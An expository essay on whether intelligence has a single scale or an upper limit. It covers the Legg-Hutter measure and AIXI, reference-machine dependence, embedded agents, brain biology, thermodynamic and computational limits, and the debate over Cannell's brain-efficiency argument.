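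Humans and squirrels are like C and A. We don't beat squirrels at everything, because they are better at remembering where they buried their acorns, so the argument about chimpanzees has to cover only the abilities that matter. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly, suggests counting those that help a mind to predict and change the world. Choosing them is a way of assigning weights, so Kelly could object that this brings back a single scale. But for this purpose we don't have to choose the weights, because we can look at results, such as the fact that people keep chimpanzees in zoos and never the other way round.

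However, the comparison overstates what an individual human can do. As the post points out, nobody could have achieved our most impressive feats alone and from scratch. Much of the gap between us and chimpanzees is between a civilisation and a troop, so it is weaker evidence of how far one mind can exceed another.

The post also uses Kelly's argument about trade-offs against him. Human brains do many things that reasoning doesn't need, such as running a body and managing life in a group, and a machine could give up those abilities in exchange for better reasoning. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, whereas if strength in one kind of thinking usually meant weakness in another, we would expect people with good memories to be worse at logic. This evidence comes from one species, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rightly warn against extending it to machines,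 but it does count against the idea that trade-offs are a general law of thought.

### A ceiling without a scale

Kelly argues that nothing else in the physical world is infinite, so reason probably isn't either, though cosmologists don't know whether space is infinite. He then asks "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" This question assumes the single scale he objects to. If we ask it about one ability at a time instead, his essay partly answers it. Squirrels remember hiding places better than we do and calculators are better at arithmetic, so humans are not the upper limit for those abilities.

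Even if every ability has a limit, there may be no single best possible mind. If abilities compete for resources, there may be many minds that no other mind beats at every ability, just as a champion sprinter and a champion marathon runner can each be unbeatable at their own distance. These minds would form a frontier, not a single peak. Kelly's earlier picture of a landscape gives every mind a height, which assumes a way of combining its abilities into one score.

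The question is then whether people are on that frontier, or whether some possible mind could do everything we do at least as well and something better. A person exactly like you, except that they never made a mistake in mental arithmetic, would have such a mind. If intelligence is a collection of abilities, there is no obvious reason to leave this one out, though Deutsch and Chollet would say it is only a built-in calculator. Anyone who claims that people are on the frontier would have to show that reliable arithmetic must make us worse at something else. That may be true of a brain with a fixed supply of energy, but it is hard to see why it would be true of every possible mind.

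This shows that a better mind is possible, but not that a computer could be one. Kelly thinks that only something very like human tissue could think very much as we do, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our design differs from that of machines. If so, no machine will ever beat us at every mental task. But that would be true whether we kept the advantage in half of all tasks or in one in a million. In the second case, the machine would easily meet the usual definitions of superintelligence, which require it to be better than people at nearly everything and don't refer to a scale.

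## Whether a highest possible intelligence can be defined

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter think every possible mind has a place on a single scale, and that the scale has a top. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared many definitions of intelligence and summarized what these had in common as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and gets feedback, such as a person, a squirrel or a chess program. They then expressed each part of the definition of intelligence mathematically.

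### The Legg-Hutter score

An environment is a situation the agent has to deal with. In each round the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent wins them by guessing how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

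The score adds up the agent's expected rewards in all such environments, with a different weight for each:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum Σ runs over every environment μ in E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment |
| E | All the environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
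| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ |
| Υ(π) | The agent's score (the Greek letter upsilon) |

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter couldn't give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, and agents that also prefer the simplest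 pattern tend to get high Legg-Hutter scores.

An environment's simplicity is separate from its difficulty. Any agent does perfectly in a very complicated environment that always gives the full reward, but that environment still has a low weight because it takes a long program to describe.

Agents that do well across many environments score higher. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low, since chess is only one environment and takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter argue that it would rank below a crude learner that only records which actions have led to rewards. The amount of computing an agent uses doesn't affect its score, but slow learning lowers it, because the agent misses rewards while it learns. In that respect the score resembles Chollet's measure of learning efficiency.

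### The agent at the top

AIXI, an agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It predicts using Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. This method considers every computable hypothesis about what is producing the data and gives each a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. As data arrive, hypotheses that predicted something else lose probability according to Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence. The prediction is an average over all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities.

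Suppose that "add two each time" takes 10 bits to write and the longer formula takes 40. Both fit 2, 4, 6, 8, so the evidence doesn't favour either, and the starting odds of 2³⁰ to 1, or about a billion to one, in favour of the simpler one still hold. If the next number is 58, it rules out the simpler hypothesis immediately.

AIXI uses such predictions to make decisions:

1. Consider every computable environment, including every computable way of giving out rewards.
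2. Give each one a starting probability of 2^(−K).
3. Update the probabilities on everything that has happened so far.
4. For every possible plan, including what to do in response to each possible event, work out the expected reward, averaged over all the environments by their current probabilities.
5. Take the first action of the best plan, see what happens, and go back to step 3.

Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because trying something unfamiliar is worthwhile when the information could lead to larger rewards later. Exploring stops being worthwhile when there is nothing useful left to learn.

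AIXI's top score follows almost directly from the definitions. The score is a weighted average of an agent's expected reward over all computable environments. AIXI always acts to maximize that same average, so no agent can score higher. Jan Leike proves the general version in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and calls it unsurprising. Legg and Hutter say the connection is no coincidence, because they derived the score from Hutter's earlier work, which was built around the equations for AIXI.

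An agent with the highest average score can still do worse than others in some environments. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. After 12 rounds any intelligent player will say yes, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might survive. AIXI would probably be shot, even though yes was the best choice given what it knew.

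### What the mathematics proves

On this measure, a highest possible intelligence exists if agents have a finite number of possible actions and observations in each round and their rewards are suitably limited. These conditions ensure that some agent attains the highest score. They rule out the possibility that agents could keep improving towards a limit that none of them reaches, as the series 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 approaches 1.

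No computer can be that agent, because no program can calculate K for every environment. To do so, it would have to find the shortest description of each one. Some candidate descriptions run forever without producing an answer, and no general procedure can distinguish these from the ones that are just slow.

A computer can, however, come as close to the top score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this with a lookup table, using a version of the score in which later rewards count for less. If each round counts half as much as the one before, all the rounds after the 20th together count for about a millionth of the total. A program could therefore copy AIXI's first 20 actions from a table, do anything afterwards, and come within about a millionth of the top score. The proof shows only that such a program exists. If ten different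 things could happen in each round, the table would need more than 10¹⁹ entries, and nobody knows how to work out what they should be.

Hutter also designed a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. This version, described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, aims to do at least as well as any agent that stays within a set length and a set amount of computing time per round. The time it needs doubles with every bit added to the permitted length. If the limit were only 1,000 bits, about as much information as one sentence of text, it would take roughly 10³⁰¹ times as long as the agents it is compared with. Genewein and colleagues say that more sophisticated approximations exist, but that brute-force ones need very rapidly growing amounts of computing to make steady gains. Physics also limits how much computing anyone can do.

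Nobody can calculate a person's exact Legg-Hutter score either. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to find a practical way to estimate scores and found that the definition was not straightforward to turn into a test. Legg and Hutter had already suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

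### How far away the top might be

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked whether intelligence has an upper bound. It clearly would in a world that contained only noughts and crosses, or only chess, where the perfect strategy is to follow every line of play to the end of the game. Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter to build a computer that could do this for chess, but probably not for Go. Players of such games could keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. He considered the real world vastly richer than chess, and allowed that a scale of intelligence for such an open world might have no upper bound.

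Whether a scale has an upper bound also depends on its units. If I is a score between 0 and 1, someone could report 1/(1 − I) instead. A score of 0.9 would become 10 and 0.999 would become 1,000, so the numbers could grow without limit, but the ranking of agents would stay the same. Hutter preferred the original units because an extra thousandth seems like a tiny increase in intelligence. But he added that among agents close to the top, even a tiny advantage might decide which one survives, as a split second can decide a race.

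If intelligence has a maximum, agents that reach it can differ only in speed and available information. If people are close to that maximum, they would find machines faster and better informed than themselves but still comprehensible. Deutsch expects roughly the same, for a different reason. Hutter doubted that people are that close and knew of no good argument that we are near the top even among possible biological minds. He couldn't rule it out, though, because behaviour that once looked irrational often turns out to be a sensible way of pursuing some goal.

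Intelligence can also be defined so that it has no maximum. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) divides the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give by the length of the system's full description. A table of multiplication answers has to get longer as it covers more problems, so its score falls. A short program that can multiply numbers of any size stays the same length, so its score roughly doubles whenever the permitted number of digits doubles. The lack of a limit on this measure tells us little about the limits of great minds, since even a program for school arithmetic has no limit. Choi accepts that a single logic gate, one of the simplest parts of a computer, scores higher than a human brain on the gate's own tiny task.

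### Why the weights matter

The no free lunch theorem, which Towell used against Chollet, shows what would happen if the Legg-Hutter score didn't favour simple environments. David Wolpert and William Macready (1997) proved a version for methods that search for the best solution to a problem. If every possible problem counts equally, all such methods do equally well on average after the same number of tries, not counting repeated tries of the same solution.

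The version for prediction is easy to check by hand. A row of three lights, each either on or off, has eight possible arrangements. A predictor sees the first two lights and guesses the third. Each setting of the first two appears in two arrangements, one with the third light on and one with it off. Every predictor is therefore right in exactly four of the eight cases, whether it expects patterns to continue or to break.

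If all problems counted equally, no agent would be more intelligent than any other, and the idea of a highest intelligence would be meaningless. The theorem doesn't apply to the Legg-Hutter score because the score weights problems unequally. Most people would accept giving simple worlds some extra weight, since our world has plenty of regularities we can learn. But the ranking of agents then depends on how we measure simplicity, which the formula doesn't specify.

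K is the length of a program, which depends on the language the program is written in. Computer scientists call the chosen language, or the machine that runs it, the reference machine. Because every universal computer can simulate every other, changing the reference machine changes K by no more than the length of a translator program. That difference hardly matters for most purposes, but K is in the exponent in the Legg-Hutter score, so a 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

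A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Agent A gets rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 in three environments, and agent B gets 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. Suppose they do equally well everywhere else, so we can ignore the other environments. In one language, the three environments take 1, 2 and 3 bits to describe, which gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

A = 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.525

B = 0.4/2 + 0.8/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.5

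In another language they take 3, 2 and 1 bits, which reverses the weights:

A = 0.9/8 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/2 = 0.2625

B = 0.4/8 + 0.8/4 + 0.8/2 = 0.65

A is slightly more intelligent by the first calculation, and B is far more intelligent by the second, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter proved that the effect can be as large as the scale allows. They describe a language in which one environment has an especially high starting probability. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a prescribed routine, but if the agent departs from it, the environment gives no reward from then on. A version of AIXI that uses this language will follow the routine as long as it expects a reasonable reward from doing so, and so it never finds out whether departing would really end its rewards. Measured in an ordinary language, this AIXI can get almost the lowest possible score.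 Similarly, for any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a language in which it gets almost the highest possible score.

Legg and Hutter had seen part of this problem in 2007. They suggested using only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between them would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. That seems plausible for sensible choices, but nobody has found a neutral way to define which machines are simple. Leike and Hutter considered requiring programs to be easy to translate to and from a standard language, but noted that someone would still have to choose the standard.

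Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of language. Solomonoff induction makes only a finite number of mistakes on any sequence that follows a fixed computable rule, and changing the language adds at most a fixed number to the total. A predictor sees the next item whatever it guessed, so the evidence eventually corrects a bad starting point. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, and it may never take the action that would have corrected it. The best possible learner from a given stream of data is therefore a more objective idea than the best possible agent, although the fixed number of extra mistakes might be large compared with what a person can learn in a lifetime.

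One agent beats another outright if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This comparison needs no weights, but Leike and Hutter show that no agent beats any other in this sense when every computable environment counts. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards what the first one does and punishes what the second one does. Someone who never made mistakes in mental arithmetic would not beat you outright, because some environment rewards your mistakes. To make such comparisons useful, someone would have to exclude these environments, which again means deciding which tasks matter.

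Other critics object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any such sum assumes we can compare and add up success in different environments, which people who reject a single scale deny. Genewein and colleagues discuss counting only tasks of current or future interest to people, but say that doing so strictly would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

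### An ideal agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. It treats its environment much as a chess player treats the board, as something it can affect by making moves but isn't part of. It can't correctly represent another AIXI either, so if two of them played each other, both would be wrong about their opponent.

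Real minds are part of the world they think about, and other minds in that world are trying to predict them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to cover this. Its agents consider whole universes that include the agent itself, and predict both their observations and their own actions. To avoid an endless chain of predictions about predictions, the theory uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs even when those programs can consult it. If a definite answer would contradict itself, the device answers at random with suitable probabilities. Two such agents can then form correct beliefs about each other, though no ordinary computer could run them exactly.

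An agent of this kind can make different choices from one that sees itself as separate from the world. Suppose two identical copies of a program must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting earns more points whatever the other does, so both copies get 1 point. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe treat their own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, so they cooperate and get 3 points each.

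The best agent by the Legg-Hutter score may therefore not be the best agent in a world of agents like itself. The proof about AIXI still stands, because it covers only environments separate from the agent. Philosophers also disagree about whether cooperating with a copy is rational, so what counts as ideal behaviour depends on a theory of decisions as well as on the weights given to environments. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents eventually settle into behaviour that is nearly the best for each agent according to its own beliefs, which is a weaker result than a highest score.

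### An endless hierarchy

Some theoretical work on computation concludes instead that cognitive systems have no top level. It models a thinking system as a computer that sometimes receives information from outside, called advice. The advice can depend on how much input the computer has read, but not on what the input was, and it can be something that no program could work out.

No program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop. But among Turing machines with five states and two symbols that start on a blank tape, the longest-running one that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. Anyone who knows this number can run any machine of this size for that many steps, and if it is still running, it will never stop. For six states the number is greater than 10²⁸⁷⁹, and no program can compute this number for every number of states. A computer that received the number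 for each size as advice could solve this problem, which no ordinary computer can.

Computers that receive more advice can solve strictly more problems, so such computers form infinite hierarchies. If human intelligence corresponds to some level in one of these hierarchies, infinitely many levels lie above it.

This argument assumes that minds are equivalent to computers with advice, which is a proposed model rather than a theorem. It also needs a source of information that no program can work out. The mathematics shows that some string of symbols would work as advice, but not how anyone could get it. The argument includes the concession that nobody knows a systematic way to do so. Its conclusion is that machines would face the same limits of computability as people, although they could be faster and more reliable. Without such advice, every universal computer with enough time and memory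 can solve the same problems, as Deutsch says.

An infinite series of better minds could still have a ceiling, because the gains could keep shrinking, for example if each gain were half the one before.

### Which view the mathematics helps

The mathematics best supports the view that intelligence has no single scale, at least in the moderate form that Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend. They expect any overall score to depend on choices that nobody can show to be correct, and Leike and Hutter proved this for the most general score anyone has proposed. The mathematics doesn't support Kelly's stronger claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because the phrase has an exact meaning once we have chosen the environments and weights, even if nobody can calculate the scores.

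If the reference machine is fixed, an agent's life has no fixed end, and a computer could in principle reproduce what a person does, then a computer could be more intelligent than that person. The person's score is below the maximum because no computable agent reaches it. Computable agents can get as close to the maximum as we like, so at least one of them scores higher than the person. Legg and Bostrom are right to that extent, but they think humans are far below the limit, and this argument doesn't show that because the machine's advantage might be only a millionth of a point.

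Chollet is right that learning from experience has a best possible form, at least on average and for a given way of measuring simplicity. The proofs don't show how close people come to it, which has to be tested by experiment. They are even less relevant to Deutsch's claim, because the Legg-Hutter score measures the rewards an agent gets, not whether it understands why it gets them.

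## What physics allows brains and computers

An ideal agent like AIXI uses no energy and takes up no space. Real brains and computers need both, so physics limits how much thinking they can do. This limit may be much lower for a brain made of neurons than for a computer.

### Why brains can't simply grow

Food supply and the size of the birth canal limited how large our ancestors' brains could grow, but farming and surgery have loosened both limits. In the Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence*, the journalist Douglas Fox asked what else would stop brains from improving.

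Size alone does little to make a brain smarter. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but cows aren't any smarter than mice. One reason is that neurons send signals along thin fibres called axons, which have to be longer in a larger brain, so signals take more time to arrive. Doubling an axon's width makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster and doubles the energy it uses. Communication already accounts for 80 per cent of the energy that the human cortex uses.

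Axons also take up room. They make up most of the brain's white matter, while the grey matter contains the neurons' cell bodies. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) reports that across 59 mammal species, white matter volume grows as grey matter volume raised to the power 1.23. Ten times as much grey matter therefore comes with about 17 times as much white matter. The volume of white matter is less than 7 per cent of that of grey matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals, but nearly 80 per cent in whales and elephants.

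Smaller neurons, packed closer together, reduce these demands. Primate neurons are unusually small for the size of the brain. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing about 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for a human brain.

But neurons can't keep shrinking, because small ones are noisy. A neuron fires when tiny protein gates in its surface, called ion channels, open and let charged atoms through. Heat can open a channel at random. A wide axon has so many channels that one random opening makes no difference, but the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single one can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably send about six false signals a second already. If they were slightly thinner, they would send more than 100 a second.

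*The Physical Limits to Genius*, Fox's updated article in Scientific American, adds Suzana Herculano-Houzel's research on diet. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may spend eight hours a day finding enough food. Humans have 86 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could feed so many only because they learned to cook about 1.5 million years ago, which let them get far more energy from the same food.

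Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, with each improvement requiring more resources than the last. Another neuroscientist, Gerhard Roth, points out that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals all have the same basic circuits for tasks like vision and navigation, although their brains look very different. This may mean that evolution has found the best way to arrange neurons. It could also mean that the arrangement is only better than similar ones, since evolution can only modify the parts that animals already have. Either way, the shared circuits are weak evidence about the limits of minds made of other materials.

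### How much room biology has left

Differences in intelligence between people show that neurons can support more intelligence than a typical brain has. The most gifted people have brains of about the same size as everyone else's, made of the same cells and running on about the same power. Part of the difference may be in the wiring. Fox describes a study of 29 healthy people in which those with the most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory, and another that linked shorter paths between areas to higher IQ. A brain with more long, direct connections would need more energy, but a person with plenty of food could supply it.

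The physicist Stephen Hsu estimated in 2014 how far such improvements might go. He assumed that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence and that their effects add up. If each variant is like a coin toss, where heads makes a person slightly more intelligent, then 10,000 tosses give 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 50. Getting 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. The chance of that is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so no such person has ever lived, but Hsu thought that genetic engineers might one day produce one. He estimated that this person's IQ would be more than 1,000 points above average, though IQ has no clear meaning that far outside the human range.

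This estimate is weak because it assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up. That assumption fits the range of people who exist, but nobody has tested it beyond them. Geneticists have linked about 12,000 variants to height, and the same reasoning implies that someone with the taller version of every one would be about seven metres taller than average, which no human skeleton could support. Some variants linked to higher intelligence may also cause harm when combined, or may be linked to it only because they are more common in families that give their children other advantages.

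Hsu can point to farm animals, which breeders have pushed far beyond the range of their ancestors. Modern meat chickens weigh more than four times as much as a 1957 breed at the same age. But many have trouble walking, the kind of hidden harm critics have in mind. Even if Hsu's figure is ten times too high, it would still put people ten standard deviations above average, well beyond anyone who has ever lived. Biology probably leaves some room for higher intelligence, but the coin calculation can't show how much because it leaves out the constraints of wiring, noise and energy.

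### Brains and chips compared

A computer doesn't have to use axons or ion channels. The table compares a brain with current machines.

| | Human brain | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to about 100 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Switching rate | About one signal per neuron per second on average, and several hundred at most | Billions of cycles a second |
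| Power | 20 watts | 1,000 to 2,300 watts for one leading AI chip; 21 million for the Frontier supercomputer |
| Memory | 59 to 590 terabytes | 0.288 terabytes for one AI chip |
| Arithmetic needed to match it, or available | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second | 5 × 10¹⁶ a second at most for one 2026 chip, using low-precision numbers |
| Size | 1.4 kilograms | Up to whole buildings |

The figures for the brain's memory and arithmetic are the least certain. Olin-Ammentorp (*More than MACs*, 2025) estimated the brain's memory by assuming that each of its 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores about 4.7 bits. By that estimate, 200 to 2,000 of the largest AI chips in his survey would hold as much as one brain.

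Whether brains still use energy more efficiently than chips depends on what we count. Olin-Ammentorp estimated that the brain of a person speaking 200 words a minute uses about six joules per word, and that language models on common AI chips use less. But chips are this efficient only when they serve many users at once, because most of the energy goes into moving the model's numbers out of memory, and a chip can load them once for a whole group of requests. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. The brain avoids much of this energy use because synapses store information where they use it.

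Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, compares arithmetic instead of words and finds that the brain does roughly 30 to 3,000 times as much arithmetic per joule as AI chips do in practice. The range is wide because nobody knows how much arithmetic the brain's activity is equivalent to.

### How close the brain is to the energy limit

Losing information always costs energy. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, there are three possible pairs of inputs, and the circuit keeps no record of which one it received. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that losing one bit of information in this way must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses 20 joules a second, so the number of bits it can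 erase each second is at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second would be enough to do everything a brain does. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent.

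The limit of 7 × 10²¹ counts bits erased per second, while the brain's figure of 10¹⁵ counts the arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do the same job. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would be seven million times less efficient than physics allows. But a single multiplication might erase a few bits or many thousands, depending on the circuit. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ operations a second and each erases 10,000 bits, it is within a factor of seven of the limit. If it does 10¹³ and each erases one bit, it is 700 million times below the limit.

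Published estimates disagree just as much. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain's power for computing and communication at about 3 watts, only 1.26 times the minimum. That calculation treats every new pattern of voltage in a neuron as erasing the previous one. *Brain activity and cognition* reports that Laughlin and his colleagues found that blowflies use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, more than 16 million times Landauer's minimum. The fly result is harder to dismiss because it measures information about what the fly sees, whereas a changing voltage may carry no useful information.

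### Cannell's argument

In 2022 Jacob Cannell argued on the forum LessWrong that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency. Yudkowsky had said the brain was about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which would leave much room for more efficient machines. Cannell replied that a machine needs far more energy than Landauer's minimum to work reliably. The forum user DaemonicSigil answers his main points in the post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

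Cannell held that a reliable bit takes about 50 times Landauer's minimum. DaemonicSigil agrees that a machine may have to use that much energy to represent the bit, but says it can recover most of the energy afterwards, so only the minimum has to become heat. Cannell also treated synapses as analog multipliers, which represent numbers by amounts of electric charge. He estimated that an analog multiplication of moderate precision takes about 6,000 electronvolts of energy. DaemonicSigil says that nothing in physics requires a machine to multiply this way, and that a digital circuit could in principle do the same multiplication using less than a third of an electronvolt.

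They disagree most about wires. Cannell argued that moving a bit uses energy for every nanometre it travels, and most of the brain is wiring. DaemonicSigil replies that a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A more practical counterexample appears in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reports the results of a contest for the best technical arguments on the subject. A user called spxtr calculated the energy lost in 100 metres of an ordinary type of coaxial cable:

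1. One watt of signal goes in and 0.094 watts come out, so the cable turns 0.906 watts into heat.
2. In theory, a signal of that strength can carry about 160 billion bits a second.
3. Each bit therefore loses about 6 × 10⁻¹² joules over the whole cable, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per millimetre.

Cannell's minimum was about 10⁻¹⁴ joules per millimetre, more than 100 times as much. The wires in real chips use about that much or more, but spxtr attributes this to engineering difficulties, not a law of physics. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, ended up much more sceptical of them.

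Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit, as brains do. He said that machines that recover it may never be practical at room temperature, and that hardly anyone is working on them. With that qualification, his argument is about what engineers can build with familiar parts. It might still be right, but it no longer shows that physics prevents a machine from being much more efficient than a brain.

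### Using more power

Even if machines never become more energy-efficient than brains, they could use more energy. Sharma puts one of the largest AI data centres at a few hundred megawatts. At 200 megawatts, a data centre uses as much power as ten million brains. With his figure for the efficiency of current chips, it performs 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, as much as 2,000 to 200,000 brains, depending on how much a brain computes. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post told Cannell "you just make more GPUs", the chips that run most AI. Cannell replied that this takes time and money, which affects how quickly AI could improve but not how far.

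*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence built from present-day chips would need far more energy than civilization can supply, though it doesn't rule out superintelligence in principle. This conclusion depends on how much computing a superintelligence needs, which nobody knows. Sharma estimates that AI computing in the world's data centres in 2024 already equalled that of 100,000 to ten million brains, and that data centres used only about 0.24 per cent of humanity's energy.

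But more computing power doesn't automatically produce better thinking. Genewein and colleagues point out that a simple exhaustive search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, even when given more computing power. Programs improved mainly because researchers found better ways to choose what to search. A data centre with the computing power of 20,000 brains may therefore be no more intelligent than one person if it runs a poor program.

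### The limits on any computer

Landauer's principle limits how much information a machine can erase with a given amount of energy, but it doesn't limit how much the machine can compute. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing information if it keeps enough to run each step backwards. But every real machine makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which unavoidably produces some heat.

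Energy also limits speed. Hans Bremermann proposed in the 1960s that a given mass can process only so many bits a second, though other physicists criticised his reasoning. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, used a more recent theorem, by which a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is a very small constant from quantum mechanics. He applied it to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop that uses all its energy, including the energy in its mass, for computing. By E = mc², that is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the laptop could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

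Memory has a limit too. According to Jacob Bekenstein, the information in any region can't exceed an amount proportional to its radius multiplied by its energy. For an object with the size and mass of a brain, this limit is about 10⁴² bits, while Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain stores fewer than 10¹⁶. Lloyd's one-litre laptop could store about 10³¹ bits, which is below Bekenstein's limit because it is the most that hot radiation with the laptop's energy can hold.

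Nobody will ever build that laptop, because to use all its energy it would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than 500 million degrees. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Just removing its errors would take about as much power as the Sun gives out. Others have found stricter limits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers the maximum speed by a factor of a thousand if the parts of the computer work at the same time, and by a factor of a billion if the steps must run one after another.

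A more useful comparison is a kilogram of ordinary matter, which Lloyd calculated could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second if each atom stored one bit and the computing used the natural forces between particles. That is 10²⁵ times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Engineers could fall short by a factor of a billion billion and still build a machine ten million times as powerful as a brain of similar weight.

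The speed of light makes it harder for a computer to benefit from being larger. In one cycle of a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second, light travels 30 centimetres. A computer as large as the Earth would need at least 42 milliseconds to send a signal from one side to the other. Signals between the two halves of a human brain take from a few milliseconds to a little over 15, according to Werbos and Wack. Each part of the computer could do an enormous amount of work while waiting for a signal, but that helps only with problems that can be divided into separate pieces.

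### Problems that stay hard

Some problems grow so quickly that no realistic amount of computing can solve them by trying every possibility. A puzzle with 400 yes-or-no choices has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible answers, or about 3 × 10¹²⁰. Lloyd estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began.

Complexity theory studies how quickly the work of solving a problem must grow as the problem gets larger, even with the best possible method. Many important puzzles belong to a class called NP, which means that anyone who has an answer can check it quickly. Most computer scientists believe that for the hardest puzzles in NP, no method can find answers quickly in every case. If they are right, even a superintelligence couldn't find such a method.

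But these results are about the worst cases, and the cases people care about usually have structure that a solver can use. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter, although the number of possible routes has hundreds of thousands of digits. Heule's proof likewise covered all 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways of splitting the numbers up to 7,825 without checking them one at a time. A more intelligent system might find useful structure that we have missed. A nearly perfect answer is also often enough, and it can be much easier to find.

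Beliefs about the worst cases can also be wrong. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the work needed to solve the worst cases of one standard type of puzzle grows exponentially with the number of choices. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis in 2026. If the work instead grew as 2 to the power of the square root of the number of choices, for example, a puzzle with 400 choices would take about a million steps rather than about 10¹²⁰.

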